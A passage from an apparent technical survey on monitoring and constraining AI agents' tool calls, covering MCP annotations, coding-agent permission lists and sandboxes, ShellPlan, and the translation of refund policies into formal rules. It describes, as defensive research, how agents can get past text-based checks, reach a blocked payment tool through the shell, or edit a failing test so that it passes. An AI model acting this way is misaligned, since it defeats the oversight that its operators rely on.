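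Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the clauses can be more complicated than those a monitor could evaluate alone. But an agent can't make a call, even a safe one, if it fails to find the proof. The published session illustrates the method with schematic proofs and doesn't measure how often real agents would succeed.

Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the clauses hold for any agent, even a malicious one, and checked their theory in Lean. The guarantee holds in the real world only if the models of the tools are accurate. If the booking tool charged a fee that its model omitted, the family could pay more than €2,000 even though every proof was correct. A language model with a fixed prompt rates the hotels, and the agreement treats its ratings as true.

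### When a tool breaks its contract

All of these methods depend on tools doing what their specifications describe. Many agents use tools that other people publish through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of 19,200 such tools with their code, using a language model as the judge, and found that 9.93% didn't match.

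Most often, the description claimed a function that the code lacked. Other tools had undeclared side effects, as in the paper's opening example of a weather tool that also stores the user's searches. Such a tool violates its frame condition but would pass a check on its result, because the weather report is correct.

The result can also be wrong. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) includes faults in which the server reports success although the tool failed. If `refund` failed this way, ToolGate would record a payment that was never made.

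The refund triple above doesn't cover the case where no result arrives. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes what can go wrong after a payment request times out. The agent may pay twice if it tries again, confirm a payment that never went out if it assumes success, or claim back money that nobody received if it tries to reverse the payment. No monitor outside the tool can remove this uncertainty. The tool has to provide a way to check whether the payment went through, or accept a unique key with each request so that a repeated request pays only once.

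#### MCP's tool annotations

MCP lets a server attach four hints to a tool:

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment. | false |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it. | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe. | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems or people. | true |

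The defaults are cautious, so a tool without annotations counts as potentially destructive. But the hints are much weaker than a contract. They can't express that a refund needs approval, and `idempotentHint` doesn't supply the unique key needed to distinguish a repeated request from a second, intended refund of the same amount.

The protocol does not check that the hints are true either. Its developer reference, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, warns that software should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. When an annotation needs to be true, Model Context Protocol (2026) advises enforcing the property elsewhere, for example in the authorization layer.

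Trofimov and Novikov counted the hints on 98,291 publicly reachable tools. They found at least one hint on 74.0% of them, but a single publisher had published 45% of the tools and set all four hints on every one. Without that publisher's tools, the share was 52.8%.

Even an accurate hint usually has no effect. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced what happens to an ordinary tool call in 41 open-source applications and toolkits for building agents. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing. Some asked the user to approve every call regardless of the marking, but 32 of the 41 had no approval step by default.

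The researchers then paired the 25 applications in this group with a sample of destructive tools. In 60.7% of the pairs, the tool could run without anyone's approval. If every application asked the user about each tool not marked as safe, that share would fall to 5.4%, but users would get many more questions about harmless tools. The remaining pairs involve destructive tools annotated as read-only or non-destructive.

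## Specifying the effects of code and shell commands

The shop can write a precondition for `refund` because that tool does one thing. Suppose the shop's developers also use a coding agent to maintain the refund software. The agent's main tool, `bash`, passes a line of text to a shell, a program that starts other programs. It can list a directory, delete a database, install software or contact the payment provider. Its argument schema requires little more than a text command, and a list of permitted tools can only allow all of these actions or none.

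Taking the shell away has a drawback. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang et al., 2026) compared agents that had only `bash` with agents that also had separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. The separate tools helped models with weak command-line skills, but models that used the shell well were effective without them and cost much less to run that way. The separate tools are easier to constrain, however. `edit_file` has an argument for the path, so the surrounding software could check that the agent had read a file before changing it. In a `bash` call, the path may appear anywhere in the command text or not at all.

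### What `make test` does

Li (2026), in *ParseGap*, defines the effects of a command as a function of its text and the state of the machine. The state consists of the project directory, the files outside it and the environment variables that the command inherits. The effects are the processes that the command starts and its lasting changes to files. Li's test containers had no network, but a policy for a connected machine also needs network contacts:

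```
Eff(c, s) =  the processes that command c starts,
             the files it changes and
             the network addresses it contacts
             when it runs on a machine in state s
```

The command *c* is acceptable in state *s* when every effect in Eff(*c*, *s*) belongs to *P*, the set of permitted effects. The agent's trace is little help in checking this because it contains only the command and its output, and many effects print nothing.

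Developers commonly run a project's tests with `make test`. The program `make` looks up the entry for `test` in the project's build file and carries out the commands listed there, which the manual from GNU, the project that publishes `make`, calls a recipe. The effects therefore depend on the build file:

| State of the project | Effects of `make test` |
|---|---|
| The recipe runs the test program. | Whatever the tests do |
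| The recipe first deletes the folder of old results. | The same, and the old results are gone |
| The recipe first downloads sample orders. | The same, plus a network contact and a new file |
| The project contains a file called `test`, and the build file doesn't mark `test` as the name of an action. | Possibly none |

The last row shows a known problem. GNU's *Phony Targets* explains that `make` normally takes such a name to be a file it should produce. If the file already exists and depends on nothing else, `make` treats it as up to date and skips the recipe. Even the first row leaves many effects possible, since tests are programs too. A test of the refund code could pay out real money if somebody had configured it with the live payment provider's address.

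A rule that uses only the command's text has to give the same answer in all four states. If the shop forbids network access, allowing `make test` is too loose for the third state, and forbidding it may be too strict for the others. A checker could also read the build file, but a recipe can start any program, and no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do. The state also changes as the agent edits the project, so `make test` may later do something different from what a developer approved.

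### Permission lists

Coding agents nevertheless rely heavily on rules about text. All eight products that Li examined check a command's text and then hand the same text to a shell. In simplified form, a rule that lets the agent run the tests looks like this in three coding agents:

```
Claude Code   allow: Bash(make test)

Codex         prefix_rule(pattern = ["make", "test"], decision = "allow")

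Gemini CLI    toolName = "run_shell_command"
              commandPrefix = "make test"
              decision = "allow"
              priority = 100
```

Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes three kinds of rule: allow, ask and deny. A matching deny rule overrides any other, as in Cedar. The rule `Bash(make test)` matches only the exact text `make test`, while `Bash(make test *)` also covers the command with arguments. The position of the asterisk greatly affects how much a rule allows. `Bash(git log *)` lets the agent read a project's history, while `Bash(git *)` lets it run any `git` command.

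A single line may contain several shell commands joined by operators such as `&&` or `|`. Claude Code splits the line into separate commands before it applies the rules. Every command needs permission, and one forbidden command blocks the whole line. If Claude Code can't parse a command, it asks the user. Commands on a built-in list of read-only programs, such as `ls` and `grep`, normally run without a prompt. When users approve a command and choose not to be asked again, Claude Code saves a rule for it, so a project's permission list can grow one approval at a time without anyone designing it.

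Codex, described in OpenAI's *Rules*, compares a rule with the command's list of words instead of its raw text, and applies the strictest rule that matches. It splits a script into separate commands only if it consists of plain words joined by any of four common operators. A script with variables, wildcards or loops counts as one long command, which a rule for `make test` doesn't cover. Rule writers can attach examples of commands that a rule should and shouldn't match. Codex tests these when it loads the rules, so a mistake can show up before the rule takes effect. The rule for Gemini CLI follows the format in Google's *Policy engine*, where each rule has a priority.

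A command can pass a check of its text and still have effects that the policy forbids. Li found that this happened in all eight products. Anthropic warns that a deny or ask rule for the shell "isn't a security boundary around the program" and directs users who need such a boundary to the sandbox.

#### CARE's staged check

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to extract more information from a command's text. Their program rewrites the command into a standard form without running it, then scores its structure, the kind of program it starts, the paths it includes and its resemblance to known dangerous patterns. Reading a system file adds less to the score than writing to it. The program allows commands with low total scores and blocks those with high ones. A language model judges the cases in between, unless the fixed checks have already found strong evidence against the command.

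On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless commands, CARE wrongly flagged 0.91% of the harmless ones. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed harmful commands and false alarms, was 85.64%. These figures imply that it caught about three quarters of the harmful commands. The language model contributed little, since F1 was 84.99% without it. CARE uses a small part of the machine's state, such as where the project directory is and where links between files lead, but it judges each command separately and without access to the user's request. Liu and colleagues present it as an addition to a sandbox, not a replacement.

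### Sandboxes as specifications of effects

A program can't open a file or a network connection by itself. It has to go through the operating system, which can refuse. A sandbox is a set of such refusals that applies to a process and to every process it starts. Its configuration is a specification of effects, and for the shop's project it might be:

```
may write      the project directory, a temporary directory
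may not read   the home directory, apart from the project
may contact    the server that hosts the project's software packages
```

Whoever writes this policy doesn't need to read the build file. If the recipe for `test` downloads sample orders from another server, the connection fails, whether the recipe uses a download tool, a Python script or a program the agent just wrote. In the notation above, the sandbox keeps file changes and network contacts within *P* for every command and every state. It usually restricts what programs can do, rather than which programs can start.

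The sandbox also stops an agent from getting around the rules on `refund` by contacting the payment provider from a command line, as long as the policy doesn't allow connections to the provider.

The two best-documented products, Codex and Claude Code, have different sandbox defaults. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs local commands in a sandbox by default, with network access off and writes limited to the project and temporary directories. Some folders inside the project stay read-only, including `.git`, which holds its version history. Test runners and package managers inherit these limits, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, so `make test` runs under them too. In Claude Code, the user has to turn the sandbox on. Commands can then write to the project and a temporary directory, and Claude Code prompts for approval the first time a command needs a new network domain.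 This sandbox covers shell commands but not the agent's built-in file tools or its MCP servers.

File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic points out that an agent with open network access could send out any secret file it can read, while an agent with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

#### From a written policy to system settings

*Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents under strict policies, turns security controls published by the US standards institute NIST into settings for the network, the file system and the agent's user account. All network traffic has to pass through a filter, most of the file system is read-only, and the agent has no administrator rights. Before each run, small programs test these restrictions. If a restriction doesn't work, the researchers discard the run and start again with a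 fresh machine.

By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if the sandbox can't start, for example because a required package is missing. A company that relies on the sandbox would need to turn on the setting that makes the program exit instead.

Researchers are also making these limits finer. *Sandlock* (2026) has the operating system's kernel enforce a policy's fixed limits and a supervising process make the decisions that depend on what the program does as it runs. It can distinguish between addresses on the same server, so the shop could allow payment lookups but forbid refunds. A rule about whole servers would have to treat both alike. *Flowsh* (2026) runs each shell command in its own sandbox and allows input and output only through monitored channels, so it can control how information moves between commands.

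#### Where a sandbox is weaker

A text rule blocks a command before it runs, while a sandbox blocks a forbidden operation only when the command attempts it, after earlier operations have already run. If the recipe deletes the old test results and then attempts a blocked download, the results are gone and the tests haven't run. Sandlock's design includes reversible file changes, which would help here, but nothing on the agent's machine can take back a message that has already reached a server.

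A sandbox with fixed lists of paths and servers checks each operation separately, as the $42 cap does, so it can't express rules like "run the tests before publishing a release" or "publish at most once". A monitor with temporal rules could enforce those while the sandbox limits what each command does.

Some ordinary programs don't work in a sandbox. Docker, which many projects use to start a test database, is incompatible with Claude Code's. Users can list commands that should run outside the sandbox, and the agent may propose to rerun a failed command there. According to Anthropic, an existing allow rule that matches the command's text also approves the rerun. In Codex, the rules exist to decide which commands may run outside the sandbox. The Codex line shown earlier therefore permits more than the Claude Code line beside it. It lets `make test` run outside the sandbox without asking, so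 the sandbox no longer limits what the recipe can do. A developer whose tests already work inside the sandbox is better off without that rule.

Internally, OpenAI requires Codex to run in one of its two sandboxed modes. A central network policy allows expected destinations, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

### ShellPlan

A developer can also restrict the language in which the agent writes its commands. Zhou and colleagues did this with Haskell programs and a type checker. Li's ShellPlan, from November 2026, restricts the agent to a subset of Bash, the shell language that coding agents already use.

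In most agents, the checker and the shell interpret a command's text separately, so the check is unreliable when their interpretations differ. ShellPlan interprets the text once, compiling it into a plan, a tree whose leaves are single commands, each with a fixed program name, arguments and any input or output files. If the text uses a feature outside the supported subset, ShellPlan refers the command to the user. Otherwise it checks the plan against the policy, fills in variables and wildcards, checks the resulting arguments again and starts the programs directly, without passing the text to a shell.

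#### Specifications for individual utilities

The program name alone doesn't determine what a command does, so ShellPlan has specifications for 20 core utilities, including `grep`, `sort`, `find` and the read-only parts of `git`. Each specification states the allowed options, the values they may take and how many file names may follow. For example, `uniq`, which removes repeated lines, may be given at most one file name. Anything not listed goes to the user. An earlier prototype without these specifications let through 32 of 55 test commands that broke the policy, although it interpreted the commands correctly.

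As with `make`, the arguments to `git` aren't enough to determine its effects, because a project's settings can change what it does. ShellPlan therefore inspects those settings before each `git` command. The settings are a list that a program can check, whereas a `make` recipe can be any code.

#### What Li proved

The first theorem is about which programs ShellPlan starts. ShellPlan runs no part of a command it doesn't approve. When it approves a command, every process it starts directly is either a command from the plan that passed all the checks or one of a few fixed, read-only test commands of its own.

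The second theorem bounds the effects, but only for plans made up entirely of specified utilities. Every process belongs to the plan, to ShellPlan's own checks or to trusted settings on the machine. Every file that changes is an output file that the policy permits, a temporary file from `sort` or an index that `git` refreshes. The proof makes two assumptions:

- The programs and settings outside the project directory, and the environment variables that ShellPlan inherits, are trustworthy. An attacker may control the files inside the project and any text the agent reads.
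- Each specified utility behaves as its specification describes. If the arguments are on the list, it writes no other files and starts no programs except those that trusted settings call for.

Nobody has proved the second assumption, because that would mean verifying the utilities themselves, so Li tested it instead. ShellPlan matched the real programs on whether an option takes the next word as its value for all 1,213 options tested. In 765 runs of `git` with permitted settings, no unexpected program started. These tests cover only particular versions, so an update to a utility could make a specification wrong.

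`make test` falls outside the second theorem. If the shop permits it, ShellPlan guarantees that it starts `make` with the argument `test` and nothing else, but does not limit what the recipe then does. The same is true of `npm` and the Python test runner `pytest`. When Li replayed recorded agent runs under a policy that also allowed `pytest`, 44 of the 398 approved commands, all of them `pytest` runs, had effects beyond those the read-only rules permit. A coding agent can hardly work without running tests, so it still needs to run them in a sandbox, whose settings ShellPlan never changes.

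#### Ordinary tasks with and without ShellPlan

Li gave ten models ten harmless tasks each. In four of the tasks, Li deliberately asked for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support. Nobody was available to approve commands, so any command that ShellPlan referred to the user failed, and the agent could then try another way.

| | Without ShellPlan | With ShellPlan |
|---|---|---|
| All ten models | 93 of 100 | 74 of 100 |
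| Six frontier models | 60 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Six frontier models, standard tasks only | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Four smaller models | 33 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

The frontier models failed only four tasks that they could do before, all of which involved unsupported features. The smaller models failed almost half of the tasks they could do before, presumably because they are worse at finding another way to write a command. If a person had been there to approve commands, fewer tasks would probably have failed, but there would have been more interruptions.

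ShellPlan's approval rate depends heavily on how an agent writes its commands. In recorded runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, ShellPlan approved 343 of 456 read-only commands. In runs of another agent, OpenHands, it approved none of 108, because that agent began every command with `cd`, the change-directory command, which ShellPlan doesn't support. Supporting `cd` and a line-numbering utility would remove about 90% of the refusals in the two sets. The checks were fast, taking a median of 1.3 milliseconds per task.

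### Changes that are permitted but wrong

Suppose a test fails because the shop's software accepts a $50 refund, and a developer asks the coding agent to fix it. The agent could repair the code that enforces the $42 limit, or it could edit the test to expect the $50 refund to go through. Either way, the agent changes one file inside the project, contacts no server and runs `make test`, which passes. A permission list, a sandbox and ShellPlan treat the two edits alike because their rules cover which programs run and which files change, not what the files should contain.

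Anthropic likewise notes that, under every form of isolation it describes, an agent that can write to the project can modify its code. OpenAI recommends that developers review Codex's changes as they would a colleague's. To reject the second edit automatically, the shop would need a specification of the refund software itself, for example that no refund above $42 succeeds, stored where the agent can't edit it.

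## Turning operating procedures and business rules into formal specifications

A real shop's rules start as a document for its staff, often a standard operating procedure (SOP), which sets out the steps, checks and exceptions in a task. To use the document with a monitor, someone has to decide what each sentence requires of the agent's tool calls, and some sentences require nothing.

### One refund policy, sentence by sentence

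Suppose the shop's refund policy has seven sentences:

| | Sentence | What a monitor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Authenticate customers before you open their orders. | A rule on calls, but "their" needs a database fact |
| 2 | Refund an order only within 30 days of delivery. | A rule that needs a database fact |
| 3 | Every refund needs approval from the returns system first and may not exceed $42. | A rule on calls |
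| 4 | Before you pay, tell the customer the amount and get a clear yes. | A rule on a call that depends on the conversation |
| 5 | Send a confirmation after each refund. | A rule on calls |
| 6 | Apologise for the trouble, but never speculate about why an item broke. | Nothing, since it concerns only what the agent says |
| 7 | Make reasonable exceptions for loyal customers. | Nothing, since it is too vague |

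The first five sentences lead to this specification, in simplified notation:

```
before get_order(o):   the agent has authenticated a customer c
                       owner(o) = c                        (database)

before refund(o, a):   today - delivered(o) <= 30 days     (database)
                       an earlier approve(o, a) succeeded
                       a <= 42
                       confirmed(refund, o, a)             (conversation)

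before done:           every refund of an order has a later
                       send_confirmation for that order
```

Formalizing even the easy sentences requires choices. Sentence 2 doesn't specify which event must fall within the 30 days. The specification uses the date of payment, so a customer who complains on day 29 and gets approval on day 31 receives nothing. The formal rule also requires the approval to be for the same order and amount, a condition that sentence 3 omits but the shop surely intends.

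The test `confirmed` is less precise than the others because, as in LeanGuard's experiments, something has to decide whether a reply like "fine, I suppose" is a clear yes.

Omitting sentence 6 also makes the specification looser than the original policy, while omitting sentence 7, which grants a permission, makes it stricter. The monitor would reject a regular customer's request on day 31, even though an employee could have made an exception. The shop could rewrite the sentence as "customers with at least ten orders have 60 days". Checking the rule would then require only facts from the database, but the agent would have no discretion left.

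### How much of a real policy becomes rules

Sankar and colleagues did this for the three customer-service policies of τ²-bench. LeanGuard's 45 rules for the enforceable parts break down as follows:

| Policy | Length in Lean | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 288 lines | 14 |
| Telecom | 136 lines | 14 |
| Retail | 97 lines | 17 |

Another 62 lines contain shared definitions. Each policy has one rule that permits its tools and one that checks the form of the arguments. The other 39 rules contain the actual requirements. In retail, for example, the customer must own the order, the agent must read the order's status before changing it, and a cancellation needs one of the allowed reasons. The number of rules is a poor guide to the work involved. The airline rules, which include the conditions for cancellations, flight changes and compensation, take about three times as many lines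 as the retail rules.

LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls in the tests, 164 of them solely because of the two rules that go beyond the written policies.

Xiao and colleagues applied a narrower standard to the same three policies. Their library contains the 37 rules that a program can check from tool names, arguments and the order of calls, and omits any rule that requires data from the database. Under this standard, sentences 3 and 5 and half of sentence 1 of the shop's policy would qualify. Neither 37 nor 45 can be expressed as a share of the policies, because the total depends on how rules are counted, and sentence 3, for example, could be one rule or two.

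A rule that is easy to check isn't necessarily important. One of the 37 rules forbids the agent from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. A shop would probably care much more about who owns an order, but checking that requires looking it up in the database.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) found in *POLICYGUIDE* that steps in a fixed order make up 54.0% of the telecom policy, but only 4.7% of the airline policy and 3.6% of the retail policy. Most airline and retail rules are prerequisites for a single tool call, which a list of conditions can express. A telecom repair, in which the agent diagnoses a fault, instructs the customer and then checks the result, needs a representation of the whole procedure.

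### Constraint trees in SOPBench

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced a representation for prerequisites in *AgentOrca*, which they later expanded into *SOPBench* (2025), a benchmark with 167 tools in seven customer-service domains and over 900 test cases. Each tool that can fulfil a customer's request has a tree of conditions. There are four ways to build one:

| Type | Requirement | Example for `refund` |
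|---|---|---|
| Single | One condition holds. | The customer owns the order. |
| And | All conditions hold. | The returns system agrees, and the amount is at most $42. |
| Or | At least one condition holds. | The customer gives the right password or the right emailed code. |
| Chain | All conditions hold, and the agent checks them in order. | The order exists, and then its delivery date is recent enough. |

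The types can be nested, so an "or" may be the first condition in a chain. Each condition also lists the tools that can verify it, and those tools may have conditions of their own. The agent has to work out which checks to make, and in what order, from a written description.

The trees make it easy to generate tests. If a tool requires three conditions, the researchers vary which of them hold, and a language model invents a customer and database records to match. An agent passes if it breaks no condition, leaves the database in the right state and makes every required check, so an agent that skips a check and guesses correctly still fails.

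These trees are good at expressing alternatives and exposing omitted checks. But every condition applies before an action, so a tree can't require the agent to send a confirmation after a refund.

Even these machine-readable rules lose some of their content when a program converts them. Xiao and colleagues compiled the trees into contracts and replayed 5,435 recorded runs that were known to contain violations. The contracts caught 75.1% of them. Giving the monitor perfect information about whether the main action succeeded raised this to only 75.4%. They attribute the remaining misses to gaps in what the contracts cover, not to misread traces.

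A formal version can also be useful as text for the agent to read. *Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) converted SOPBench's constraints into pseudo-code and gave it to six models in place of the official prose. The pseudo-code never did significantly worse than the prose, and it gained up to 16.0 points where the prose worked badly.

### Procedure graphs in JourneyBench

Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IVR*, represent a whole procedure as a graph in a benchmark called JourneyBench. Each node is a task with its own description and tools, and the conditions on its outgoing arrows refer to tool results. One node of the refund procedure might be:

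```
task    request approval
tools   approve
next    if result == "granted"   go to  pay refund
        if result == "refused"   go to  explain refusal
```

This makes the branches explicit and gives the researchers a systematic way to create exceptions. For each path through a graph, they added one version in which a tool fails and another in which the customer withholds required information. They then removed the calls that could no longer take place from the expected sequence. This produced 703 conversations about online shopping, loans and telecoms.

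They compared two kinds of agent. One had the entire procedure in its prompt. The other saw one node at a time, and ordinary code used the tool results to choose the next node. A run scored zero if its sequence of calls differed from the expected one in any way. Otherwise, its score was the share of correct arguments. GPT-4o scored as follows:

| Situation | Entire procedure in the prompt | One node at a time |
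|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| Information is missing | 0.309 | 0.530 |

GPT-4o's average score over the three domains rose from 0.564 with the entire procedure to 0.717 when it was given one node of the graph at a time. Nearly all of the gain came from cases where something went wrong, since the graph made almost no difference when everything worked. GPT-4o-mini, given one node at a time, scored 0.649 and beat GPT-4o with the entire procedure. Both models are from 2024, and newer ones may need less help.

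The scoring allows only one correct sequence per conversation, so a harmless extra lookup counts as a violation. The graphs also contain no loops, which makes them awkward for a procedure that repeats a step until it succeeds.

### PolicyGuide's saved position

The workflow graphs in Kang and colleagues' PolicyGuide system also have nodes for what the agent says and how the customer replies. GPT 5.4 generated one graph from each τ²-bench policy. Each node has a condition that marks the step as complete.

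In PolicyGuide, a second language model reads the conversation before the agent answers a message. It finds the first incomplete step for each open request and sends the agent an instruction for that step. Ordinary code saves which step each request has reached. If a customer interrupts a kettle refund to ask about a lamp and then returns to the refund, PolicyGuide still has a record that they haven't agreed to the amount.

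PolicyGuide can therefore detect a skipped step long before the agent proposes a risky call. In some telecom repairs, the customer changes the phone's settings, so the agent never makes a risky call and a monitor that waits for one would never intervene.

Kang and colleagues measured how many tasks a GPT 5.4 agent completed correctly in all four of four attempts:

| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
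|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 46.0% | 59.6% | 19.3% |
| A model checks each call that would change data | 58.0% | 60.5% | 20.2% |
| PolicyGuide | 62.0% | 61.4% | 61.4% |

The average rose from 42% without a guard to 62% with PolicyGuide, mostly because of telecom, where fixed sequences are most common. The graph was essential. On a set of 40 telecom tasks, PolicyGuide reached 67.5%. The score was 35.0% when the second model had the original policy text instead of the graph, and 32.5% when the agent had the graph in its own prompt but no second model.

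These gains come without a guarantee, because a language model judges whether each step is complete. PolicyGuide also intercepts only the first unauthorised change after each customer message, so an agent that ignores the instruction and immediately repeats the call can make the change.

### MANTRA's two translations

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, have a language model translate the same part of a manual in two independent ways. One translation is a list of checks for a particular task. For the kettle, with the lamp as order 4472, the list might be:

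```
call(refund, order=4471, amount=38)
no_call(refund, order=4472)
call(approve, order=4471)  precedes  call(refund, order=4471)
```

The other is a model of the procedure, which describes when the agent may use each tool and what each use changes. An SMT solver then searches for traces, up to a fixed length, that one accepts and the other rejects. If the third check were missing, the solver could find a trace in which the agent pays the refund before requesting approval. The remaining checks accept this trace, but the model of the procedure rejects it.

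The solver also looks for traces that the model of the procedure accepts but exactly one check rejects. That check may be too strict, or the model too loose. MANTRA uses each disagreement to repair the translations automatically, and a person has to intervene only if that fails.

Anand and colleagues used this method to create 285 tasks in six domains from manuals that can run to 50 pages or more. They report that their checks constrain agents more tightly than the checks in existing benchmarks do, and that individual checks help locate an agent's mistake. Unlike JourneyBench's scoring, the checks accept any trace that satisfies them, so an agent may solve a task in several ways.

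The two translations can agree and still be wrong. If both count the 30 days from the order date instead of the delivery date, the solver won't detect the error.

### From documents to Cedar

Mondl and colleagues built a system that translates an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into Cedar. Gemini 3 Pro writes the rules, and Cedar's own tools check them for syntax errors, nonexistent fields, contradictions and rules that can never apply. Gemini 2.5 Flash judges whether the rules match the documents. Gemini 3 Pro revises the rules in response to both checks.

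Mondl and colleagues tested the system on MedAgentBench, a set of tasks for agents that work with electronic medical records. Earlier researchers had written an 88-rule policy for it and coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues report that their system covers substantially more of the policy, but their evaluation doesn't count how many of the 88 rules it covers. It lists the 29 Cedar rules that blocked something in replays of recorded runs. Of these, 15 come from the policy document and 14 from the code of the earlier researchers' tools.

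The high blocking rates in this test are weak evidence that the translation is good, because a policy that forbade every change would have scored 100%. On the benchmark's ordinary tasks, the Cedar rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record.

The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before a change. Like sentence 4 of the shop's policy, both depend on the conversation. Each fired 416 times, so the replay probably recognised few or no valid confirmations. The experiment didn't measure how many legitimate tasks an agent could still complete under these rules.

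### VeriGuard's generated code and proofs

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model write each policy as a Python function that allows or denies an action. The model also writes preconditions and postconditions for the function. Three stages of checking follow:

- The system looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them, for example whether the 30 days end with the customer's request or with the payment. If no user is available, it picks the most plausible reading.
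- It generates test cases and revises the function until they pass or it reaches a limit on the number of attempts.
- Nagini, a program verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function satisfies its conditions. If the proof fails, the error goes back to the model.

When the agent later proposes an action, another language model extracts the function's arguments from the agent's data, which may include free text. The function then makes the decision. A proof about the function therefore doesn't guarantee that it receives the right date or amount.

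On Agent Security Bench with Gemini 2.5 Flash, VeriGuard reduced the average success rate of attacks from 51.9% to zero. A simpler guard, in which a language model judged each action directly, also stopped every attack, but with it the agent completed only 40.2% of its tasks, compared with 63.3% with VeriGuard. When the researchers added VeriGuard's stages one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added the proof, so this benchmark doesn't show that the proofs prevented any attacks.

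The proof also depends on conditions that a language model wrote. If the model counts the 30 days from the order date in both the function and the conditions, the proof still succeeds. Miculicich and colleagues therefore say that the guarantee depends on the user checking that the generated conditions match what they want.

### Valid in form and wrong in meaning

Like Cedar's analysis, a parser or a theorem prover examines only the formal text, so it can't detect a valid rule that states the wrong requirement. For example, in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a user describes a starting situation and a goal, and a planning program finds the steps between them. Suppose the request is to refund the kettle and email the customer, but the translated goal includes only the email. The translation is still valid PDDL, and a planner can find a plan for it, but the customer doesn't get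 the money.

Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model's formal translation is valid but describes the wrong problem in *Planetarium*. They asked GPT-4o to translate descriptions of simple planning problems, such as stacking blocks, into the planning language PDDL without giving it any examples. Of its translations, 96.1% were valid PDDL and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The researchers checked this by converting each translation and its reference version into graphs, adding any facts that the goals implied and testing whether the graphs matched, so two different descriptions of the same problem counted as equivalent.

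Dantas and colleagues rely on this result when they call specification the bottleneck for safe agents. Their survey gives the share of correct translations as 24.8% to 34.2% "on one benchmark". The lower figure is GPT-4o's score in *Planetarium*, but the higher one isn't in that paper's abstract.

The range is a poor guide to translating business rules today, because *Planetarium* first appeared in July 2024 and GPT-4o is far behind current models. The task was also harder in one respect than translating a sentence about refunds, because about 97% of the benchmark's problems contain more than 20 facts, and one wrong fact can make the whole translation wrong.

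Newer studies don't simply replace the figure. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) tested models on 13,203 *Planetarium* problems and again scored validity, solvability and meaning separately. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested six current models on goals that video game testers had written informally. They report significant progress, with occasional failures when the wording was ambiguous or the formal description of the game was too limited.

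### Checking a translation

One way to check a formula is to translate it back into English and have a person compare the result with the original. Xiao and colleagues do this for ContrAgent's rules. They also limit errors in the translation into a formula by having the language model write placeholders, which ordinary code replaces with tests from a fixed list, so the formula can't contain a test that the monitor doesn't support.

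Back-translation works well for catching a wrong number or a missing condition, but it can hide an ambiguity. The strong and weak approval rules could both translate back to "no refund before approval", and the reviewer would accept either one.

Well-chosen test traces can expose such differences. For the approval rule, a session in which the agent only looks up a parcel is enough. For the 30-day rule, a useful case is an order placed 35 days ago and received 20 days ago. A shop manager can decide whether the agent should pay in that case without reading any logical formulas. VeriGuard generates its tests automatically, but a model that has misread the policy may repeat the mistake in its tests. The expected answers should therefore come from someone who knows what the policy is for.

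Human review can reject a large share of generated specifications. For JourneyBench, a language model wrote ten procedure graphs, and five contact-centre workers independently checked whether each was logical, coherent and suitably complex. A graph passed only if all five workers approved it on every criterion, and four of the ten did. Generating all ten took less than an hour, whereas Balaji and colleagues estimate that experts would need weeks to write comparable graphs by hand.

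Reviewers can also compare finished rules with recorded conversations. Sankar and colleagues had a language model judge LeanGuard's sessions against the original written policies. It flagged 88 sessions in which LeanGuard had allowed every executed call and given the agent feedback on the calls it blocked. An audit found that some of these sessions broke requirements missing from the formal rules, while in others the judge was wrong. For example, the judge objected to 18 phone roaming activations that LeanGuard had allowed because the customer's line was abroad.

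## Learning specifications from recorded agent runs

A shop without a written refund procedure may still have thousands of recorded agent sessions. Specification mining searches for a formula or automaton that describes these sessions. The result can document what an agent does, help predict its next step or flag an unusual session. Using it as a policy is riskier because the recordings include the agent's mistakes and habits as well as its good practice.

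### A machine built from four traces

Suppose the shop has recorded four sessions, and the returns system granted every approval in them:

```
1  authenticate, get_order, approve, refund, send_confirmation
2  authenticate, get_order
3  authenticate, get_order, approve, get_order, refund, send_confirmation
4  authenticate, get_order, approve, refund, send_confirmation,
   get_order, approve, get_order, refund, send_confirmation
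```

Session 1 is the kettle refund, and in session 2 the agent answers a question about a parcel. In session 3 the agent reads the order again after the approval, perhaps to check that nothing has changed. Session 4 contains two refunds, only one of which includes this second read.

The simplest thing to extract is how often each call directly follows another:

| After | Next call (number of times) |
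|---|---|
| start | `authenticate` (4) |
| `authenticate` | `get_order` (4) |
| `get_order` | `approve` (4), `refund` (2) |
| `approve` | `refund` (2), `get_order` (2) |
| `refund` | `send_confirmation` (4) |
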